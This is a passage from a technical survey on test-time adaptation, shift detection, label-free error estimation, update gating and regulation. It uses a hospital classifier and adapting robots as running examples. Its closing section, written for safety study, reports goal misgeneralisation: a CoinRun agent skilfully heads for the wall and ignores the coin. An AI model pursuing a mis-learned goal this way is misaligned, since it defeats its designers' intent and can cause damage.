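where a is the input's feature vector, w_i is the weight vector for the class and θ_i is the angle between them. Tent does not change w_i, so the network can raise the largest logit either by making a longer or by turning it towards w_i.

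Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If an input's feature vector has length 5 and its cosines with the weight vectors are 0.8 and 0.6, its logits are 4 and 3 and its confidence is 0.73. Doubling the feature vector's length without changing its direction raises the logits to 8 and 6 and the confidence to 0.88. Keeping the length at 5 but turning the vector until the cosines are 0.96 and 0.28 raises the confidence to 0.97.

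Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation lengthened the feature vectors of known and unknown images alike. This is a problem for detection because unknown inputs normally have shorter vectors. ROSETTA still minimises entropy on the presumed known images, but it replaces UniEnt's entropy maximisation with two other losses:

- The **angular loss** is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a presumed known input's features and a running average for its predicted class. Minimising it turns the features towards that average.
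- The **norm loss** is the sum of the absolute values of a presumed unknown input's features. Minimising it makes them smaller, which brings the logits closer together.

In the example, shortening the original vector from length 5 to length 1 lowers confidence from 0.73 to 0.55 but does not change the predicted class. A known image in the wrong group should therefore be more likely to keep its correct label than under entropy maximisation, though this is not guaranteed because the parameters are shared.

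ROSETTA, added to Tent, reached 84.34% accuracy and 93.75% AUROC on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 84.31% and 92.28% for UniEnt. On ImageNet-C, it reached 48.01% and 57.35%, compared with 47.53% and 56.33%. These gains are small, and accuracy and AUROC still conflict. On CIFAR-10-C, the angular loss improved both, to 85.66% and 85.63%, but adding the norm loss raised AUROC by 8.12 points and lowered accuracy by 1.32 points.

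ROSETTA's advantage over UniEnt may also depend on the set-up. When Hu and colleagues reran both methods with batches of 100 instead of 200, ROSETTA's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 85.06%, below UniEnt's 92.15%. They used a single random seed.

### Similar classes and larger tests

House numbers are easy to distinguish from cats and trucks. A new lung disease is likely to look much more like the diseases a chest X-ray classifier was trained on, so tests with similar classes are more relevant to the hospital.

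Li and Shelhamer repeated their experiment with CIFAR-100-C, which contains other everyday objects and animals, as the unknown classes. Tent did much less damage. Its AUROC was 77.02%, compared with 77.61% for the frozen network, and its accuracy rose to 87.23%. Li and Shelhamer suggest that what a network learns from similar images may carry over to the known classes. But UniEnt's AUROC was only 81.50%, down from 87.22% with house numbers. The sigmoid version of Tent nearly matched it at 81.43%.

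Hu and colleagues made the task harder by treating 80% of the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as known and the rest as unknown. All ten adaptation methods had an AUROC between 59% and 65%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics gave 62.06% and UniEnt gave 62.21%, so UniEnt's more complicated updates barely improved detection.

On ImageNet-C, Li and Shelhamer used unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as garlic bread when the known classes include hot dogs. They varied the share of unknown images and did not reset the network between corruptions:

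| Method | Accuracy with 25%, 50% and 75% unknown | AUROC with 25%, 50% and 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.2%, 18.2%, 18.2% | 43.5%, 43.5%, 43.5% |
| Tent | 7.2%, 5.6%, 4.0% | 45.2%, 42.7%, 39.2% |
| OSTTA | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 43.8%, 43.0%, 41.9% |
| UniEnt | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 50.1%, 53.6% |

Most of these AUROCs are below 50%, which is worse than guessing. OSTTA and UniEnt roughly doubled the frozen network's accuracy, but neither detected unknown classes well enough to be useful. A vision transformer adapted with SAR did much better, reaching 53.7% accuracy and 68.5% AUROC when half of the images came from unknown classes, so the type of network matters a lot.

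Li and Shelhamer write that accuracy and detection both got worse as the share of unknowns rose. Accuracy did fall for the three adapting methods in the table, but UniEnt's AUROC went up, and the vision transformer was most accurate when 75% of the images were unknown. They also conclude that the methods cope better when unknown images arrive in separate batches, but this made almost no difference for UniEnt. Its accuracy was 35.7% with one unknown batch after each known batch (50% unknown) and 32.5% with three (75% unknown), both within 0.2 points of the results for mixed batches.

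Even the ranking of methods can reverse between datasets, so a hospital could not safely choose a method based on its results on images of house numbers. On ImageNet-R, which shows known objects as cartoons, paintings and sculptures, SoTTA's AUROC was 78.01% and UniEnt's was 39.16%.

### Skipping updates that would not help

The methods above choose which inputs to adapt to by guessing whether their classes are known. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, instead predict whether an update would improve the answer. They studied CLIP with the single-image method TPT. On ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fewer than 10% of the updates corrected a wrong answer, and some made a right answer wrong.

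Their method, CAS, decides before each update:

1. Make 64 views of the image, most of them slightly altered, and keep the 10% with the most confident predictions.
2. Give each of these a weight based on how similar its probabilities are to those for the original image. The weights sum to one.
3. Add up the weights of the views that have the same predicted label as the original. If the total is high, skip the update and use the frozen model's answer.

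If six views have equal weights and two disagree with the original, the score is 0.67. Images near a boundary between classes tend to score low, and these are the ones an update is most likely to correct.

On ImageNet, CAS scored a useless or harmful update above a useful one 91.10% of the time. MCM, a confidence score for detecting unknown classes, did so 63.82% of the time. Skipping 85% of the updates reduced running time from 7.76 to 2.55 hours, while accuracy rose slightly from 68.88% to 69.03%.

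CAS does not detect unknown classes. If every view of a COVID-19 scan looks like pneumonia to the model, CAS skips the update and the frozen model still outputs "pneumonia". The hospital would need a separate detector to flag the scan for referral.

### Errors against referrals

Whether adaptation is worthwhile depends on the consequences of mistakes and referrals. In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives 800 scans of known diseases and 200 of unknown ones. It can use a frozen classifier or an adapted one, and both refer scans that they classify with low confidence.

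| | Frozen | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Known disease, right answer | 540 | 660 |
| Known disease, wrong answer | 100 | 60 |
| Known disease, referred | 160 | 80 |
| Unknown disease, answered wrongly | 40 | 90 |
| Unknown disease, referred | 160 | 110 |
| **Total errors** | **140** | **150** |
| **Total referrals** | **320** | **190** |

The adapted classifier makes 40 fewer errors on known diseases but misses 50 more unknown ones. If each referral carries a penalty of 1 and each error a penalty of e, as in Chow's rule, the total penalty is 140e + 320 for the frozen classifier and 150e + 190 for the adapted one. The totals are equal at e = 13, so adapting gives a lower total when e is below 13 and a higher one when e is above it. For example, the frozen and adapted totals are 1,020 and 940 at e = 5, and 4,520 and 4,690 at e = 30.

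Selective risk, the error rate on answered scans, would be misleading here. The adapted classifier is wrong on 150 of the 810 scans it answers (18.5%), while the frozen one is wrong on 140 of 680 (20.6%). The adapted classifier has the lower selective risk but makes 10 more errors because it answers more scans.

Missing an unknown disease may also be worse than misdiagnosing a known one. If misdiagnosing a known disease carries a penalty of 5, adapting gives a lower overall penalty only while the penalty for missing an unknown disease is below 6.6.

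The share of scans that show an unknown disease has an even larger effect. Suppose each classifier's error and referral rates stay the same within the known and unknown groups. If fewer than one scan in six shows an unknown disease, the adapted classifier makes fewer errors and fewer referrals, so adapting is better for any value of e. If half of the scans do, as in most of the benchmarks above, adapting is better only when e is below 1.75. Benchmarks with so many unknown inputs may therefore make adaptation look worse than it would be in an ordinary hospital. However, the share could rise quickly in an outbreak of a new disease, and freezing the classifier could then become better than adapting it.

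## Testing, monitoring and undoing updates

Adaptation can weaken detection, but a system can still use detection to control how it adapts. It can monitor incoming data for changes, estimate whether errors have risen, test a proposed update before using it, and restore the old network if the new one does worse. Estimating errors is the hardest step because every method that works without labels depends on an assumption about the shift.

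### Noticing a change in the stream

A single scan from an epidemic looks ordinary, so scoring each input separately misses the shift. A two-sample test instead compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones. Raw images contain too many pixels for most such tests, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers. They then applied one of several tests, including these:

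- The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** looks at one number at a time, such as the predicted probability of pneumonia, and finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. With 14 such numbers, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/14, or about 0.4%, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** looks at all the numbers together. It compares how similar images are within each batch with how similar they are across the two batches.
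- The **chi-squared test** compares how often the classifier predicts each label.

Suppose a classifier normally labels 18% of scans positive, but labels 34 of the next 100 positive. The chi-squared statistic for this difference from the usual rate is (34 − 18)²/18 + (66 − 82)²/82 ≈ 17.3. This is well above 3.84, the 5% significance cutoff for two labels, so it is strong evidence of a change.

Rabanser and colleagues found that testing a trained classifier's outputs was the best way overall to detect shift, even when the shift was not a label shift. That may not hold in hospitals. In the mammography experiment by Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on the outputs missed most scanner changes, so a hospital should test internal features too.

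A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, lasting changes. Let x_t be a daily reading, such as average uncertainty, rescaled so that it normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chart calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.9 give sums of 0.7, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0. If a new scanner raises the average reading to 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches h = 5 after about 10 days. Waiting for a single reading above 3 would take about 44 days on average.

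Monitoring also requires repeated testing, which makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran a separate test at the 5% level every week would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. Sequential tests avoid this by using limits that cap the chance of a false alarm across all checks combined, so the hospital can check whenever it likes.

A two-sample test can also require a lot of computation, because it may compare every new batch with a large store of old data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a detector that instead calculates in advance how many familiar inputs should exceed certain confidence thresholds. It raises an alarm when too few inputs in a recent window exceed them, and it takes about 100,000 times less computation than the best earlier method. But Tent raises a network's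 confidence, so adapting with it could hide the shift from this detector.

None of these alarms shows whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then having a person label the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the original network misclassifies many of them, the shift is probably harmful. But these images are the least typical of the old data, so the network's error rate on them may be well above its overall error rate on new data.

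### Estimating error without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the error rate from confidence alone. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), works like this:

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out scans from the training hospital. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 10% of those scans fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
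3. Count how many of the new hospital's scans fall below 0.62. If 18% do, the estimated error is 18%.

The estimate can be right even if the scans below the threshold aren't the ones the classifier gets wrong. There only need to be as many correct answers below the threshold as mistakes above it, because the two then cancel out. In tests on several kinds of shift, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

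Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator works for every shift. For example, the faulty scanner and the epidemic described earlier can produce identical images, while the error is 26% in one case and 10% in the other. Any estimate based only on the images is therefore off by at least 8 percentage points in one of the two cases.

More generally, unlabelled data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine p*(y|x). Knowing p*(y|x) is enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. Garg and colleagues show that knowing the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, is not enough.

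Engineers can also estimate accuracy on new data by comparing the predictions of several networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for many neural networks, plotting accuracy on new data against accuracy on old data gives nearly the same line as plotting how often pairs of networks agree on each. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. The paper does not claim that this pattern always holds.

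*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained networks. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the networks by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a negative correlation means the method tended to rank worse networks higher.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
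| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, the usual test until then, but much worse on the two medical datasets. The X-ray test was unusually hard because it included only women who were ill, which combined a change in patients with an extreme label shift. But changes in disease rates are common in medicine. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, found that no label-free way of choosing a network had proved reliable when class frequencies changed.

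A label-free estimate is therefore a good enough reason to collect labels, but a weak one for changing a medical classifier. If a radiologist labeled 100 randomly chosen scans, the measured error rate would have a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 10% from 26%.

### An alarm for a network that keeps changing

Most monitoring methods assume a frozen network. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor a network that changes after every batch. Their method raises an alarm when the average error since deployment demonstrably exceeds the original network's error on familiar data by more than a set tolerance. If labels arrive, the method requires little more than independent data and a bounded loss.

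Without labels, the monitor counts how often the network is uncertain. Call an input flagged if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Then

error = flagged − flagged but right + wrong but not flagged

The monitor can observe only the first term. It replaces the other two with the share of familiar inputs that were flagged but right, which gives a lower bound on the error. This is valid if, on average over the stream,

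flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right on familiar data + wrong but not flagged now

Suppose the network's error on familiar scans is 10%, the tolerance is 5 points, and 5% of familiar scans are flagged but right. Two different shifts both raise the share of flagged scans to 30%:

| | Harmful shift | Mostly harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged but right | 8% | 20% |
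| Wrong but not flagged | 4% | 2% |
| Actual error | 26% | 12% |
| Estimated lower bound | 25% | 25% |

The alarm is correct in the first case. In the second, it is false because the actual error is within the 15% limit. The assumption fails in that case, since 20% is more than 5% + 2%. Checking the assumption requires labels.

Adaptation also changes what a given level of uncertainty means. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold for each version of the network, using the same 1,000 labelled familiar examples. In their tests, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps under severe noise and raised none on ordinary ImageNet images. It also detected a collapse they caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. The assumption held in most cases after a short initial period. The monitor worked poorly with methods that adapt only the final layer, but it worked better when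 it measured distance from the class averages instead of uncertainty.

The guarantee limits the total probability of a false alarm (to 20% in these experiments), but not missed failures or delays, which may matter more in a hospital. Averaging over the whole deployment adds to the delay. If a network's error rate were 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumped to 40%, the average would take another 200 batches to reach 15%, even if every label were available.

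Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, directly limit how often a robot fails by having it ask an expert to take over when its predicted action error exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold by running trial tasks. For example, with 100 trials, ten candidate thresholds and 90% overall confidence, a threshold would meet a 10% failure limit if at most three trials failed. The robot adapts by adding the expert's corrections to its memory while its parameters stay fixed, and a theorem guarantees that the limit still holds as the memory grows. The guarantee assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as the real tasks and that an expert is available.

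### Accepting an update or rolling it back

A proposed update should beat the current network on data that neither has trained on. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed to check this by labeling only the scans that the two networks diagnose differently. If they give the same diagnosis, they are both right or both wrong, so the scan cannot affect the difference in their accuracy.

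Suppose the old and new networks disagree on 300 of 10,000 scans. Their accuracies on the 10,000 scans can differ by at most 3 points, so a hospital willing to accept a 5-point loss needs no labels, though it should allow for sampling error. A stricter hospital can have a radiologist label only the 300 scans. If the new network is right on 180 of them and the old one on 120, the update improves accuracy by 60/10,000, or 0.6 points.

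Balachandran's sequential version, DISCERN, can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. It certified 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The basic guarantee assumes that the input distribution is stable, although there is a variant for drifting data.

The label-free certificate is best for small changes, such as compressing a network. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so it will not pass a test that requires little disagreement with the old network. An update that fixes a third of the diagnoses from a new scanner would need to be tested with labels.

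In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) try to judge updates without new labels. Their method combines labelled old data, unlabelled new data and an assumed limit on how much the right answers have changed. Unlabelled inputs cannot establish that limit. On a forest-cover dataset, the method rejected every update, including some that would have raised the error by up to 2.75 points. It also rejected every Tent update on corrupted images, but only because one term in the bound was 45.9 points, which was too large for any update to pass. Ariq and colleagues do not count this as a valid certificate and say that certifying unrestricted neural networks remains an open problem.

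Hospitals can also install an update and reverse it if performance drops, but testing first is safer. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared the two approaches by inserting 12 harmful updates into a robot system. A test on 30 new episodes for each version rejected all 12. Automatic rollback caught only nine, because the other three lowered performance too little to trigger it. Rollback also acts only after the harmful update has been in use.

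*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds two precautions. The system keeps the old model if a trial of the new one is inconclusive. It also updates its record of normal data only with inputs that pass quality checks, so that corrupted data cannot gradually come to count as normal.

Updated networks should be tested for more than accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe. Tent, for example, improved accuracy on known classes but made house numbers harder to detect as unfamiliar. A hospital should therefore check that an updated network still refers examples of unfamiliar diseases, and set its referral threshold again.

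### SHIFT-JEV, from alarm to update

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, put most of this loop into one system. It uses language models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. Most of the tests used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on four familiar tasks, they faced ten shifted environments:

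- three new subjects: banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets and exam questions;
- two sets of news stories with different topic frequencies;
- one set of requests in which half fitted none of the specific intents on offer;
- four sets with altered options: a new order, new wording, an added near-duplicate, or no correct answer.

Some of the shifts were severe. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's accuracy was 73.3% on the familiar tasks but 18.4% on the banking requests, where it was still far too confident.

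SHIFT-JEV decides when to abstain by predicting the risk of an error from signals such as entropy, the highest probability, the gap between the top two options, and the number of options. It learns how to combine these signals from familiar data and two other datasets that stand in for shifted data. The full version also checks whether the model predicts that it will give a valid answer and, with the smaller model, whether changing the order of the options changes the answer.

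The system then tests possible thresholds on separate labelled data, from strictest to most permissive. For each one, it calculates an upper limit on the error rate among answered inputs, with 90% confidence. It stops at the first threshold whose limit is too high and keeps the one before it. To certify an error rate below 10%, it needs at least 22 answers without a mistake, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. For 5%, it needs at least 45.

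The results below are for a 10% target. They cover nine environments and three training runs, or 27 tests per model, and exclude the environment without correct answers. The "prediction sets" method builds a set of options designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, and the model answers only when that set has a single option.

| Method | 0.6B model: target broken | 0.6B model: coverage | 4B model: target broken | 4B model: coverage |
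|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |

On the smaller model, the learned uncertainty score was much safer than the highest probability, with only slightly lower coverage. On the larger model, the difference was small. The learned score probably did better because it takes the number of options into account, and a probability of 0.5 means something different with 77 options than with two. The extra signals and thresholds in the full version did not reliably help.

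The certificate applies only if the calibration data and the new inputs come from the same source. It doesn't cover unseen shifts, so the counts in the table are evidence only about the environments tested. When the target was 5%, the full system never exceeded it, but only because it answered almost nothing.

Distance from familiar data barely predicted errors. It ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 54% of the time with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one, and guessing would score 50%. The exam questions, for example, were close to familiar data, but the models often got them wrong with high confidence.

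**Monitoring.** Distance was much more useful for detecting that a stream had changed. A CUSUM chart of distance detected 97–98% of complete changes of subject, after about 12 inputs. That chart and the charts based on confidence almost never detected changes in topic frequencies. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels detected 95% of those changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, against a target of 5%.

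After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold. On the exam questions, the switch reduced the share of streams that broke the 10% target from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. When many requests fitted none of the specific intents, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

SHIFT-JEV updates the model only when labelled examples arrive. It trains a new version on 300 of them, mixed with some from earlier tasks, and compares it with the old version on 80 others. The new version replaces the old one only if it is better by a statistical test at the 10% level and loses no more than 5 points on earlier tasks.

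The test uses only the examples that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the update fixes 8 answers and breaks 2, it passes, because a useless update would do at least this well 5.5% of the time. If it fixes 12 and breaks 6, the gain is the same 7.5 points, but the chance rises to 11.9% and the update fails.

Saeed and colleagues tested both models in sequence on banking requests, a control stage with no shift, financial tweets and the requests with missing intents. The smaller model finished with an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. The larger model finished at 79.9%, 0.4 to 1.4 points below the other methods. Its update for financial tweets was rejected in all three runs because 80 examples were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

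The gate prevented useless updates, rejecting the control stage every time with both models, but it explains little of the smaller model's higher accuracy. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, while removing the examples from earlier tasks lowered it by 4.8. An earlier gate that allowed updates only after a detected shift or drop in performance did 4.6 points worse. It never let the model adapt to the requests with missing intents, where the model was not failing but could still improve a lot. An alarm is therefore a good reason to consider an update, but updates can also be worthwhile without one.

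Every accepted update also required a new abstention threshold. When this was set with only 160 examples, the smaller model's error rate on the original tasks was 11.6%, above the 10% target. The system still declined every banking request, even though accuracy on them had risen to 56%.

### How regulators treat models that change

Medical regulators traditionally assess a fixed product, and a manufacturer may need new approval before changing it significantly. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the FDA's final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The FDA announced an earlier final version in December 2024.

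Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For the X-ray classifier, a plan might permit retraining for new scanners if the updated network reaches a stated accuracy on labelled scans from each one. The manufacturer could then make that change without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. Adding a new diagnosis, for example, would probably fall outside a plan that covered only new scanners.

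The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

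Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help identify substantial modifications, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. Balachandran suggests using DISCERN's records as evidence of compliance with both, but a record of accuracy alone would not show that a provider had met all its duties.

The Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so the original date is unreliable.

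A manufacturer can satisfy both systems more easily with occasional, tested updates than with a network that changes after every batch. With the latter, the manufacturer would have to define acceptable changes before seeing the scans that cause them, and show that the network stays within those limits. Label-free methods cannot yet show this for an unrestricted neural network.

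## Agents that adapt, explore or ask for help

An agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier that misreads one scan starts afresh with the next patient. A robot that places a foot badly starts the next step off balance, perhaps in a position it rarely encountered in training. Even if mistakes were independent, a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions) that errs on 1% of steps would make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step tasks. In practice, one mistake often makes others more likely.

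Unlike a classifier, an agent can also learn about new conditions by acting. It can infer them from the results of its own movements, or run a small test before committing itself. These methods can show how the world has changed, but usually not what people would want the agent to do in response, so it may have to stop and ask.

### Inferring the new conditions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, taught a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg to adjust its walk within a fraction of a second. The method's full name is Rapid Motor Adaptation. The robot cannot measure friction or the weight of its load directly, but both affect how its joints move in response to a command. Training has two stages, both in simulation:

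1. The simulator describes the conditions with 17 numbers, covering mass, motor strength, friction and terrain height. An encoder compresses these into eight numbers, z. By trial and error, the policy learns to choose actions from z, the robot's current state and its last action.
2. An adaptation module learns to estimate z from the last half-second of states and actions. The robot walks using the module's own poor early estimates, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking.

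On the real robot, the module updates its estimate of z about ten times a second, and no parameters change. This is more like correcting for label shift than like Tent, because the system estimates a few numbers and gives them to a frozen network. Errors cannot build up in the fixed parameters, and a bad estimate disappears as new data arrive. However, the robot can only adapt to changes similar to those its designers simulated.

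In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training range, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A policy trained to cope with all conditions without knowing them succeeded in 62.4%. Removing the adaptation module lowered success to 52.1%, but that comparison is less fair because the policy had learned to rely on z. With the true z instead of an estimate, the robot succeeded in 76.2% of runs, so the estimates worked nearly as well. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and descended hiking-trail stairs in 70%, although it had never encountered stairs in training.

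Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, extended the idea to changes in the robot's own body. Their module estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk, and it detected sudden changes within about 0.4 seconds. These are the success rates on a real robot, with ten trials per condition:

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
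|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but half of the trials with a 5 kg load failed, so Li and colleagues' phrase "stable locomotion" overstates the result.

The amount of history an agent uses also matters. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a robot that compares several models of itself, including one for the failure of each leg, and uses whichever best predicted its recent movements. A short history makes this choice sensitive to measurement error, while a long one includes data from before a change.

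### Testing before committing

Ordinary walking may not give the robot the information it needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the floor ahead is oily. Crossing an oily floor causes a fall, which has a penalty of 50, while a detour has a penalty of 8. Crossing without checking has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the robot should take the detour. If it can test the floor with one foot for a penalty of 1, it needs the detour only when the floor is oily, and the expected penalty falls to 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6. But if the test itself has more than about an 11% chance of causing a fall, taking the detour without testing is better.

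Collecting data on a real robot is risky. Kumar and colleagues considered even three to five minutes of it potentially impractical, because a robot that cannot yet walk on a surface may fall and break. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports an experiment that took this risk, collecting about 30 minutes of real movement for each task with 20 different policies. The researchers used the data to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, then trained the walking policy further inside that model. Success rose from 0% to 80% with a 15 kg load and from 0% to 100% on an oiled surface.

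Each condition had only five trials, so 80% means four successes. The method is practical if the robot will carry the same load for months, but it's too slow to handle an unexpected patch of oil. Amodei and colleagues suggest trying risky actions in a controlled setting first, but this has the same limitation because someone has to know in advance what to try.

### What an adaptable agent must know

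Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent must learn a causal model to adapt widely. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them. They proved that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of shifts, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward.

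The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not change the conditions that determine its reward. Diagnosing a scan qualifies, but walking does not.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- The agent must handle every "local intervention" on the relevant variables, including hidden ones, and every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing friction at a certain value.
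- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here is also necessary when it has to identify the shift itself.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes only finely tuned exceptions.

The proof looks at when the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a drug that gains 3 points if a patient's lungs are inflamed and loses 1 if they are not. Let a be the unknown probability of inflammation when a patient is exposed to dust. Now consider a mixture of two shifts. With probability q, the patient is exposed to dust. Otherwise, the patient is certain to have healthy lungs. The expected gain from giving the drug is

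q × (3a − (1 − a)) − (1 − q) = 4aq − 1

An optimal doctor therefore starts giving the drug when q passes 1/(4a). If an observer sees the doctor switch at q = 0.4, then a must be 0.625. If the observer repeats the test with no dust and the doctor switches at q = 0.8, the probability of inflammation without dust must be about 0.31. The observer can thus infer from the doctor's decisions that dust causes inflammation and by how much. The full proof applies this method to one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

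Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version. If the agent's expected reward is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after a known shift.

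The theorem shows that an adaptable network's decisions under all the shifts carry the same information as a causal model, but not that the network contains a separate, readable one. It also does not provide a way to train such a network. The training data may be insufficient, because scans and diagnoses from one hospital generally cannot establish whether the disease causes the image features or the reverse.

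The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the walking robots, because their actions change their surroundings and they adapt to only a few kinds of change. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that affect their environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to learn only a less complete causal model.

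The most important limit for safety is that causal knowledge can serve any goal. Richens and Everitt show that an agent with a causal model of its environment can use that model to maximise any reward that depends on the same variables. For example, knowing exactly how dust causes inflammation would help someone cause it as much as it would help a doctor prevent it.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

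An agent can keep its skills after a shift but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. Plaut describes the experiment in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped and dodged as well as before, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand wall.

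"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had no way to tell which goal its designers meant. The risk of learning the wrong goal is an objection to making agents more adaptable. Suppose an agent that has learned the wrong goal can complete 50% of unfamiliar levels, and adaptation raises this to 90%. It now reaches the wrong place more often, so if reaching that place did damage, the agent would be safer without the adaptation.

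More varied training, such as putting the coin in random places, would have removed this ambiguity, but only if the designers had thought of it. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear surfaces. If a vase is in the way, nothing in the robot's training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot could push the vase to find out whether it breaks, but that would not show whether the owner minds.

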